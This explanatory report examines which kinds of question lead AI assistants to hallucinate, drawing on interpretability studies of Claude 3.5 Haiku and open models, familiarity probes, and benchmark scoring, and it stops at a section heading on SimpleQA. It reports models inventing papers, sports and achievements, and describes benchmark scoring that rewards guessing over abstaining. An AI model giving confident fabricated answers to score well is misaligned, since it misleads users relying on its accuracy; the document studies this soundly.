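# Which questions make AI assistants hallucinate, and whether the pattern carries over from studied models to deployed products

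## Three kinds of risky question, and what it means for a pattern to hold

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes give false answers in the same fluent tone as true ones. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although it is false or nothing in the model's training text or the conversation supports it. A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, or declining to give a specific answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Research on a few models has found three kinds of question that tend to produce confident false answers: questions about names the model recognises but knows little about, questions about obscure subjects, and requests for citations. It is less clear whether the same questions produce false answers in everyday assistants, because companies train those assistants to abstain, give them standing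 instructions and often connect them to a search engine.

Researchers don't agree on what "hallucination" means. For *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues reviewed the text-based papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues would keep the term for confident wrong answers, since a reader who sees "I'm not sure" at the start of an answer at least knows to check it.

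*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucinations, which conflict with the training data or with text the user supplied, from factual errors, which conflict with the world. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks it in late 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics, it may well answer Tokyo. That is false, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it is consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not class it as a hallucination. If a user's document places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and the model answers "Paris", the answer is factually correct but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document. The distinction makes sense, but outsiders can seldom apply it because most companies keep their training data private. When a test checks answers against a key, it counts factual errors whatever their origin, and the broad definition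 above covers both hallucinations and factual errors.

Abstention is also not always clear-cut. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test made up of questions about concepts that do not exist, includes a manual check of 64 replies in which the model abstained. In 17.2% of them, the model went on to make false or invented claims about related concepts.

### The three kinds of question

A familiar-name question asks for a detail the model may lack about a person or thing it can identify. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of their co-author Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai's name presumably appears often in the scientific text that such models learn from, while his birthday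 is hardly mentioned.

A long-tail question, such as who ran the post office of a particular small village in 1931, is about a subject that appears rarely in the training data. There is a statistical reason to expect errors on such questions. A model can't work out a birthday from other facts, so it has either memorised the date or has to guess. From this, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors for models fresh from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. The share of such patternless facts that the model gets wrong should be at least the share that appears exactly once in the collection. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

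In a citation request, the user asks the model to name papers, court cases, books or links, or to say who wrote them, for example, "Give me three articles on how hedgehogs sleep, with authors and years." Models can learn the rigid format of references more easily than their arbitrary content, so a made-up reference looks much like a real one.

One question can belong to all three kinds. On 9 May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none of them searched the web. Each gave a different title. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, described a Carnegie Mellon dissertation from 2002, DeepSeek's app a Harvard one from 2005, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout an MIT one from 2007. All three titles and years were wrong. The question is a citation request because it asks for a work. It is also a long-tail question because the dissertation is obscure, and probably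 a familiar-name question because Kalai has published so much. If a study files such an error under only one kind, its results can't show which property of the question caused it.

### From a trained model to a product

Pretraining produces a text predictor. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and includes training to abstain and to refuse harmful requests. Post-training can also encourage guessing. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" has no chance. Kalai and colleagues argue that tuning models to do well on such tests leads them to guess. If so, how often a model abstains depends on its developer's choices as well as on the model's knowledge.

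Companies then add a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation, and updates to it do not apply to developers who reach the model by other means. Anthropic does not publish the versions it uses when web search is on. An earlier edition of the same document contains the app instructions for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which describe two of the three kinds of question. Anthropic had the model warn users that it might hallucinate about very obscure people or topics. For citations, Anthropic had the model give a warning in one version and avoid citing particular works on niche topics in a later one. Other instructions prevent the model from answering at all. Under Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the app prompt of 9 November, the model does not give a dose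 of a child's over-the-counter medicine from memory if it cannot find the label.

A one-sentence instruction can make a model more likely to admit uncertainty. Kim and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory with no search tool or document. They asked each question in many wordings. Among the questions a model got wrong at first, 36% drew a confident wrong answer under every wording. Once the wordings included an invitation to say "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the share on which the model never answered correctly but admitted uncertainty at least once rose from 2% to 32%. Because one admission was enough to move a question from the first group to the second, these results show that the models could abstain on such questions, but not how often they would do so for an ordinary user.

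Researchers mostly reach models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model without going through the company's app. A deployed assistant is the product people use, made up of the model with its post-training, system prompt, tools and filters. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chat website between March and May 2026. Across nine benchmarks, the systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

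They also tried to close the gap by adding publicly circulating approximations of the companies' system prompts to the API requests. For the five systems with such a prompt, this only reduced the average size of the gap from 6.5 points to 6.4. Some of the gap may come from the app and API running different versions of a model, which nobody outside the companies can rule out. Wang and colleagues also switched web search off, or asked Gemini not to use it, so their comparison leaves out what may be the largest difference between a studied model and a product.

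### Two ways of counting

Suppose a model faces $N$ questions and gives $C$ correct answers, $P$ partly correct ones and $W$ wrong ones, and abstains $A$ times. Two rates matter most:

$$\text{error rate}=\frac{W}{N},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{W}{P+W+A}$$

The error rate is the chance that a question gets a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the chance that a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so its denominator excludes correct answers. This measure comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book benchmark of 6,000 expert questions. A grader model (a language model that marks another model's answers) sorts the replies into the four groups. If the correct answer is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. The benchmark also instructs models to answer only if they are confident, which few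 users would think to do.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) instead uses "hallucination rate" to mean the error rate, $W/N$, and gives a separate figure, $W/(C+W)$, for the share of wrong answers among those a model commits to. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's announcement of the work by Kalai and colleagues, also uses the error rate when it compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. OpenAI therefore reports hallucination rates of 75% and 26%, where the AA-Omniscience formula would give 99% and 33%. The two models gave almost the same share of right answers and differed mainly in how often they abstained.

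### What "the pattern holds" can mean

Saying that the pattern holds in another model might mean that the model has the same internal mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers traced a circuit in which recognising a name suppresses a default tendency to decline to answer, and *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) tests for a commit-or-abstain mechanism in ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral, Phi and Gemma families. Such evidence can explain how an error arises, but it does not show how often the error occurs. A product could contain the mechanism while its system prompt or search tool prevents most of the errors.

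A second claim is that the ranking carries over, so the kinds of question that produce the most errors in the studied models also produce the most in the new one. This is the claim a user could act on, since they would know which answers to double-check. There is some reason to expect models to share weak spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to pick the same wrong option, more so if they are accurate or come from the same developer. But models that pick the same wrong option may still differ in which kinds of question they get wrong most often, particularly when they are free to abstain.

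Systems can keep the same ranking even if the questions they get wrong change. On AA-Omniscience, Wang and colleagues found that their seven systems ranked in nearly the same order through the API and through the chat websites, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. That helps people choose between assistants, but all seven could still have changed which questions they got wrong. The share of correct answers on that benchmark fell from 49.9% to 46.0%, which could reflect more mistakes or more abstentions.

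The third claim, that the error rate itself is similar, is much stronger. The two OpenAI models had nearly equal accuracy on SimpleQA, but their error rates differed by a factor of almost three. The ranking of question types by risk could stay the same after a change of that size, if every type became safer in proportion, or it could reverse.

For example, a hypothetical model might know the answers to 5% of questions about obscure subjects, 40% about half-known subjects and 90% about famous ones, and always be wrong when it guesses. One version of the model answers every question, while a more cautious version answers 10% of the obscure questions, 80% of the half-known ones and all of the famous ones, including every question it knows the answer to.

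| Subjects (invented figures) | Answers known | Error rate, always answering | Questions answered, cautious version | Error rate, cautious version | Hallucination rate, cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 5% | 95% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Half-known | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Famous | 90% | 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Obscure subjects are by far the worst kind for the version that always answers. For the cautious version they are the safest, and half-known subjects are the worst, although the model knows exactly what it knew before. The hallucination rate gives yet another order. It is highest for famous subjects, because the cautious version never abstains on them and so turns every gap in its knowledge into a wrong answer, even though such gaps are few. (For the version that always answers, the hallucination rate is 100% throughout.)

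These figures are hypothetical. They show what could happen if post-training taught a model to abstain mainly when it did not recognise the subject. If training also made the model cautious about details, it might answer 50% of the half-known questions instead of 80%. If those answers still included the 40% it knows, its error rate on half-known questions would be 10%, the same as for famous subjects. Finding out which case a real assistant resembles would require separate counts of its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each kind of question.

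## How recognising a name led Claude 3.5 Haiku to a wrong answer

In the hypothetical example above, the cautious model made most of its mistakes on half-known subjects because it seldom abstained on them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a real mistake that looks similar and traces part of the cause inside the model. The mistake was made by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named one he did not write, but it declined to name any paper by a less well-known researcher.

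### Features and attribution graphs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through layers of artificial neurons. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the output of Haiku's neurons using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the start of an apology. The researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

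An attribution graph shows which features led the model to produce a particular token in reply to a particular prompt. Its arrows show which features strengthen or weaken others, or make the token more or less likely. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep the most influential parts and group similar features by hand. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, reports that this trimming typically makes a graph ten times smaller while reducing the behaviour it explains by only 20%.

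The graph describes the imitation, so it only suggests how the original model works. To test this, the researchers turn a group of features up or down in the original model and check whether the reply changes as the graph predicts. For example, Haiku correctly gives "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph contains an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, its answer changed to "Sacramento".

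### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues also ran Haiku as a plain text predictor, without the formatting that marks a dialogue between a human and an assistant. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". Batkin is made up, but the model continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. When they asked it in a dialogue which sport Batkin plays and requested a one-word answer, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

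Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training. That is plausible, but the two prompts also differ in wording. An unfinished sentence that ends in "the sport of" can hardly be completed with anything but a sport, whereas a question can be answered with "I don't know".

The attribution graph for the first word of the apology contains two competing paths. Features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes more strongly towards the apology. The "can't answer" features are also active in other text where an assistant says it lacks information or disputes the premise of a question.

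The "can't answer" features get part of their input from features that are active in almost any dialogue between a human and an assistant. This suggests that the model declines to answer by default in a dialogue, unless something suppresses that default. "Unknown name" features strengthen the default. The parts of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names activate them, so they too seem to be on unless something turns them off. Their label is less certain than most, because they are active on surnames in general, and the researchers named them for their place in the circuit rather than for the text that activates them.

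To find out what turns the default off, the researchers asked the same question about Michael Jordan, and the model answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were weaker than for Batkin or completely inactive. In the graph, features for Jordan suppress them directly. The Jordan features also activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress them as well. (Other researchers had already found similar features in Gemma, Google's family of open models.)

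The word "basketball" comes from other paths, one specific to Jordan and one that favours sports in general. So the features that allow the model to answer are at least partly separate from those that supply the answer. If a name activates the first group but the second doesn't supply anything accurate, the model will produce a plausible guess.

### Turning the features up and down

The researchers tested this account by changing one group of features at a time. The table gives results from the figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Strengths are multiples of the features' ordinary activity. A negative strength pushes that activity below zero, a stronger change than switching the features off.

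| Person in the question | Features changed | Strength | Most likely replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | Start of an apology (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "Known answer" | +5 | Chess (51%), tennis (14%), hockey (9%), start of an apology (9%) |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10 | Chess (39%) |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" | −20 | Chess (88%) |
| Jordan | None | – | Basketball (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "Known answer" | −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" and "Underspecified" |
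| Jordan | "Can't answer" | +20 | Start of an apology (54%), basketball (34%) |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" | +20 | Basketball (99%) |

Most of these results fit the circuit. Each of the three changes to the Batkin question made the model invent a sport, usually chess. Turning up the "known answer" features also weakened the other two groups, as the graph predicted. For Jordan, turning down the "known answer" features replaced a confident correct answer with words that mostly suggest uncertainty.

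The last row does not match the graph. In the graph, the "unknown name" features strengthen the "can't answer" features, so turning up the "unknown name" features should have made the model decline to answer. It still answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features stayed almost inactive. Turning the "unknown name" features up further broke the model before it declined. Lindsey and colleagues report that failures like this were uncommon in their case studies.

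They also note that they needed very strong interventions, and conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. A push of 20 times the ordinary level shows that a group of features can change the reply, but it is weaker evidence that those features determine the reply at their normal strengths. The method may also favour positive results. Ameisen and colleagues say that, in their own case studies, they typically tried an intervention at different layers and used the layer with the largest effect.

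### Two requests for a paper

Haiku made the error about Karpathy without any intervention by the researchers. They first asked it to name one paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. The model replied that it could not confidently name one without checking. The "can't answer" features were active, as they had been for Batkin, and none of the "known answer" features were.

When the researchers raised the "known answer" features to 5 times their normal level, the model described Batson as a researcher who had written several papers, but still gave no title. At 15 times, it called him an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", an invented work about ethical decisions in business.

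They then made the same request about Karpathy. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that other people wrote. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though less so than for Jordan, and they were suppressing the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the active features down far enough, the model stopped naming a paper. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognising Karpathy's name was enough to turn off the "can't answer" default, even though the model did not know the answer.

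The experiment supports the first part of that explanation better than the second. Turning down the same features also disrupted the correct answer about Jordan, so they seem to help the model answer whether or not it has the facts. The experiment therefore can't show that the features were active by mistake in Karpathy's case.

One of the replies printed with the experiments also suggests that the model had learned about one of Karpathy's papers. In it, the model makes the same false attribution, gives most of the credit to two other researchers, and then names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. The model may therefore have had a correct title stored but started answering before retrieving it.

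Anthropic's public summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), is too simple. It attributes such errors to cases in which Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, whereas Haiku had at least associated Karpathy with deep learning, which is why its wrong guess was plausible. Lindsey and colleagues are more careful, saying it is unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of the model's own knowledge or only a guess about what that knowledge is likely to include, given the names in the question.

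### Predictions for users

If the circuit works this way for other questions, questions about a completely unfamiliar name should be fairly safe in a closed-book conversation, because nothing turns off the default. Questions about a famous person's best-known facts should also be safe, because the model has the answer. The risk should be highest when the model recognises the name but can't supply the detail. For example, Haiku might correctly name Jordan's sport but invent the name of his primary school headteacher, although the researchers did not try a question like that.

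Pretraining alone would produce a different ranking. As a plain text predictor, Haiku invented a sport for someone it had never encountered, so the least familiar names might well be the riskiest in that mode. They are safer in a dialogue because Haiku has a habit of declining, which depends on post-training, and other developers may not train this habit in the same way. In the ten open models that *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* covers, the push to answer builds up in earlier layers, and the push to decline comes later and is often too weak to reverse it.

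The prediction is that asking for citations is riskier with well-known authors than with obscure ones. The questions about Batson and Karpathy differed only in the name, so asking for a paper was not enough on its own to produce a false answer. But one pair of prompts can't show how often the model invents references, which takes studies of many references, or whether asking for a famous author's paper is riskier than asking for the same author's birthday.

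### From short prompts to a product

Lindsey and colleagues limit their claims to the examples they present. Their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample. The imitation is less likely to have learned features for obscure people and things, so the method works poorly on them, which seriously limits its use for studying long-tail questions.

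The method also makes it hard to explain why a model fails to decline. A graph normally includes only active features, so it leaves out suppressed "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the researchers found this circuit by comparing a known name with an unknown one and looking for features active for at least one of them. There could be other routes to a false answer that this comparison would miss.

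Haiku was a production model with full post-training, which makes it a better guide to deployed assistants than a small research model would be. But each of the four questions was only one or two short sentences, and the printed prompts contain no system prompt. The researchers had not extended the method beyond about a hundred tokens. In one version of the system prompt that Anthropic published for Haiku in its apps, the two instructions about hallucination alone are longer than that.

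Those instructions could have changed what a user saw. The warning about obscure subjects covered only information unlikely to appear more than once or twice on the internet. Karpathy is much too well known for that, so the warning probably wouldn't have applied to a typical question about a familiar name. With the citation warning, the user might still have received the wrong title, but with a caveat.

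According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 3.5 Haiku was retired on 19 February 2026, so outsiders can no longer use Anthropic's API to ask the model the four questions with and without the app's instructions.

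## The familiarity signal in other open models

Only Anthropic could examine the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but anyone can download an open model and do the same. Several groups have checked whether open models also have a signal that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and they found one in every model family they examined. The models differ much more in whether the signal leads them to decline to answer.

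### Features for known and unknown names

The first of these studies, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), came out before the work on Haiku. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on facts about almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as who directed a film. They labelled a subject "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest, so the experiment leaves out many of the half-known subjects that matter most for familiar-name questions.

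They then used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal state at a given token into features much like those traced in Haiku. They compared how often each feature was active at the end of known and unknown names. In the middle layers, they found features that separated the two groups in all four categories. One feature in the smaller Gemma was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while another was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

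The method also worked on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On songs released after Llama's training data ended, the unknown-name feature was active 76% of the time and the known-name feature 13%.

Each feature corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of change in the long list of numbers that makes up the model's internal state. Adding that pattern while the model runs is called steering. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown subjects to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The model declined some of them without steering and nearly all of them with the unknown-name direction added. After the researchers removed that direction from the model's weights, it declined far fewer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one printed example it made the model invent details about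 Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama, where the known-name direction did not reduce refusals at all.

Steering with the unknown-name direction also affected how the model recalled facts. To complete a sentence about a subject, later parts of the model attend to the name and retrieve details associated with it. Steering made them attend less to the name, even when the model could otherwise recall facts about the subject.

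The autoencoders learned their features from the base version of Gemma, which had no post-training, yet the directions they found changed how often the chat version declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training taught the model to use a signal it already had when deciding whether to decline. If they are right, any model should learn to recognise names by predicting text, whether or not its developer trains it to decline.

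### Strong pushes and ordinary levels

Ferrando and colleagues used very strong steering, adding a pattern about twice the size of the internal state. As with the experiments on Haiku, this leaves doubt about what the features do at their ordinary levels.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this directly. They first repeated the strong steering on Gemma 2 2B, and the share of unknown-subject questions the model declined rose from 33% to 79%. When they then set the unknown-name feature near the top of its ordinary range, abstentions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Abstentions rose clearly, by 12 points, only when they pushed the feature beyond any value it had reached without steering.

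Another of their experiments used 500 things that have both a common name and a rare one, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free", or "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was about 11 percentage points higher when the question contained the common name. Copying the model's whole internal state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none. So the model carries useful information about familiarity at that point, but this feature captures little of it.

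Che and Li therefore tried a broader familiarity direction, the average difference between the model's internal states for known and unknown names. They paired questions about known subjects with similar questions about unknown ones and swapped the values along this direction. Llama 3.1 8B declined the unknown questions 45 percentage points more often than the known ones. Giving known names the value of unknown ones reproduced 89% of that gap, but the reverse swap removed only 7% of it. In Gemma 2 2B, the first swap reproduced 27% of the gap and the reverse swap removed 61%.

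The difference matters because the explanation of Haiku's error about Karpathy depends on the reverse swap. For that explanation to hold, familiarity has to switch off a tendency to decline. This seems to happen to a fair degree in Gemma but hardly at all in Llama, which fits with Ferrando and colleagues failing to lower Llama's refusals with the known-name direction. Llama may still use familiarity this way by another route, since Che and Li changed only one layer at the last token of the name, and other parts of the model could have compensated.

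### Famous athletes with invented achievements

Ferrando and colleagues sorted subjects by what the model knew about them. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, sorted them by fame and then checked what the model knew, which makes it possible to compare recognition with accuracy. He studied four sizes of Bielik, a family of open models built for Polish. He asked each model in Polish to say in one sentence who or what each subject was. The subjects were athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that looked Polish.

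He measured the activity of the model's neurons at the end of the question, before it had produced any of its answer. His idea was that recalling something familiar would involve a compact group of neurons, while an unfamiliar name would leave the activity more spread out. If $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ in a layer, one of his two measures is

$$p_i=\frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},\qquad \text{concentration}=\sum_i p_i^2$$

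The score is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and $1/n$ if $n$ neurons share it equally. The other measure, entropy, also describes how spread out the activity is.

Brzezinka measured how well these scores separated the names using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. For famous and invented names, the better of the two measures reached 0.95 to 1.00 in every category and every model. Brzezinka chose the best layer each time, which inflates the result, but when he shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure, the values seldom rose above about 0.7.

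The measures separated famous names from obscure real ones just as easily, so the models were not simply reacting to made-up words. The look of a name played some part, since the measures also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82.

The answers were much less accurate than the recognition. Brzezinka collected five answers about each athlete and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade those about the famous ones. From the smallest model to the largest, all five answers were correct for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. The small models usually identified the person but added something false, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Some failures came from the grading, which could also mark an answer wrong for being cut off. A more lenient standard, which allowed omissions but not important invented achievements, raised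 the counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33.

Brzezinka then looked only at the famous athletes and found that none of his internal measurements reliably predicted which ones a model would get wrong. Ferrando and colleagues had a little more success with a different feature in an older, small Gemma model. The feature was active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, and it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which is well above chance but far below the near-perfect separation of famous and invented names.

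The Bielik models also almost never declined to answer. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people, 2 were refusals and 1 was hedged. Both refusals came from the largest model. Asking for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged models from declining, but it did not rule it out. When Brzezinka gave the same questions to Google's Gemma-4-12B, the model declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes. A smaller Gemma 4 model did not decline all five times for any of them.

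### Twelve models and ten levels of popularity

Famous and invented names are easy to tell apart, so for *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka collected 1,200 real Polish subjects, divided them into ten equal groups by Polish Wikipedia page views, and added 240 invented ones. He tested twelve models from four families: Bielik, Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and PLLuM, whose two larger models are Llama and Mistral models trained further on Polish text.

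This time he mainly used a probe, a simple classifier that learns to use the model's internal activity to tell groups of names apart. Probes separated real names from invented ones in all four families. In Bielik and PLLuM, they also gave higher scores to more popular subjects. The rank correlation between score and page views was 0.57 for Bielik-11B, but no more than about 0.1 for any Gemma 4 or Qwen3 model. Further training on Polish text raised this correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in the Mistral model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the Llama model. A name's familiarity therefore depends on the model's training text, and a person who is famous in Poland may be only partly familiar to a model trained on little Polish text.

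Brzezinka used Claude to grade the answers of the largest model in each family on 240 of the real subjects. Bielik-11B was right 6% of the time about the least popular tenth of subjects and 68% of the time about the most popular tenth. Qwen3-14B was right only 16% of the time, even about the most popular tenth. An OpenAI model used as a second grader agreed with Claude on 90% of the answers it checked.

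Of these four models, only Gemma-4-12B declined any questions. To test whether familiarity could control these refusals, Brzezinka took the difference between the model's average internal state for famous athletes and for unfamiliar ones, and steered the model along that direction. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way reduced refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them instead. Steering by the same amount in random directions often produced garbled text but never a refusal.

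The effect is large, but it has the same weakness as the earlier steering results. Brzezinka steered the model throughout its answer, and he tested the direction on the same athletes he had used to find it. He has not shown that Gemma-4-12B relies on this direction without steering.

### Recognition, knowledge and abstention

The table uses Brzezinka's results for the four larger models to compare recognition, knowledge and willingness to abstain.

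| Model | Separating real from invented names (AUROC) | Correct answers, most popular tenth | Refusals, real subjects | Refusals, invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.93 | 68% | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.90 | 43% | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 16% | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.87 | 25% of those it answered | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |

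The AUROC figures overstate recognition somewhat, since a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79. Even so, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-12B separated the names about equally well, but one never declined while the other declined about half the time. Bielik-11B had far more knowledge of popular subjects than Qwen3-14B but was no more likely to abstain on the rest. Recognising a name does not give a model the facts, and a model that lacks them abstains only if it has a policy of doing so, which its developer may or may not have trained into it.

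Whether a model declines can also depend on the subject of the question, as well as its familiarity. Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. A user who had seen it decline to describe an obscure writer might wrongly expect it to decline to describe an obscure town.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch from tests that asked small models, in English, about invented things such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe on Gemma 2 2B separated invented subjects from real ones perfectly, but the model still made up an answer about 70% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B declined every question about an invented subject, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B declined 40%. On a harder set, Gemma 2 2B declined 40% of questions with obviously invented names, but only 13%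 of questions about plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora".

Galeone and colleagues also report that the direction that detects an invented subject is almost at right angles to the one that produces a refusal. They take this as a sign that detecting and declining are separate processes. The angle is weaker evidence than the difference in behaviour, because unrelated directions in a model's internal state are nearly always close to right angles to each other, and because they found that the angle does not predict whether steering will work.

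A model's policy on declining to answer can change which questions are riskiest. Bielik-11B never declined, like the version in the earlier hypothetical example that answers everything, so it was wrong most often about the least popular subjects. Its error rate was 94% for those and 32% for the most popular.

Gemma-4-12B looks more like the cautious version. In Brzezinka's first study, it declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, so it could have given false answers about at most 14. It declined all five times for only 7 of the famous athletes and answered correctly all five times for at most another 7. That leaves at least 28 famous athletes for whom the strict grader failed one or more answers. Gemma probably half-knew many of them, since Brzezinka had chosen people who are famous in Poland. More errors about recognised names than about unfamiliar ones is what we would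 expect from the Haiku circuit. But the strict grader may have exaggerated this pattern. The lenient standard passed 14 more athletes for Bielik-11B, and a change of that size for Gemma could eliminate the difference.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tested how well models recognise names, found the same split between models that abstain and models that don't. Some often answered "unknown", while others always wrote a confident biography, even of the wrong person.

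### Larger models and the limits of the evidence

Brzezinka is the sole author of both studies, so neither independently confirms the other. All his subjects were Polish, and none of his models had more than 14 billion parameters. He asked bare one-sentence questions, without the system prompt or search tool that a product would have. He also fitted his measurements separately to each model. As he points out, similar results in several families do not show that the models represent familiarity in the same way, and they are even weaker evidence that the models share Haiku's circuit.

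Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* is the closest replication in a larger model. Vicentino looked for Ferrando and colleagues' features in Qwen3.6-27B. The best single feature separated known from unknown subjects with an AUROC of 0.81, and a probe reached 0.89. As in Gemma, the signal was strongest in the middle layers. According to Che and Li's summary, steering one feature did not make the model better at judging when to answer, and removing several made it hallucinate more.

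There is evidence of a related signal in a still larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote long answers. A simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning. Claude, using web search, produced the training labels, and a human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50.

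These probes measure the model's activity while it is giving the false detail, whereas the familiarity measurements are taken before the answer begins. The probes show that the activity of a 70-billion-parameter model contains information about its errors, but they do not show that a familiar name caused those errors. Obeso and colleagues also asked the model for as many specific details as possible, which would make almost any assistant more likely to answer.

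## Short factual questions in SimpleQA

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so outsiders can't inspect the models' internals but can ask them questions and mark the answers. OpenAI launched a benchmark for this purpose in its post *Introducing SimpleQA* (30 October 2024). SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, each of which had already been answered wrongly by at least one OpenAI model. The scores of other companies' models therefore give some idea of whether they get the same questions wrong.

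### How OpenAI chose and marked the questions

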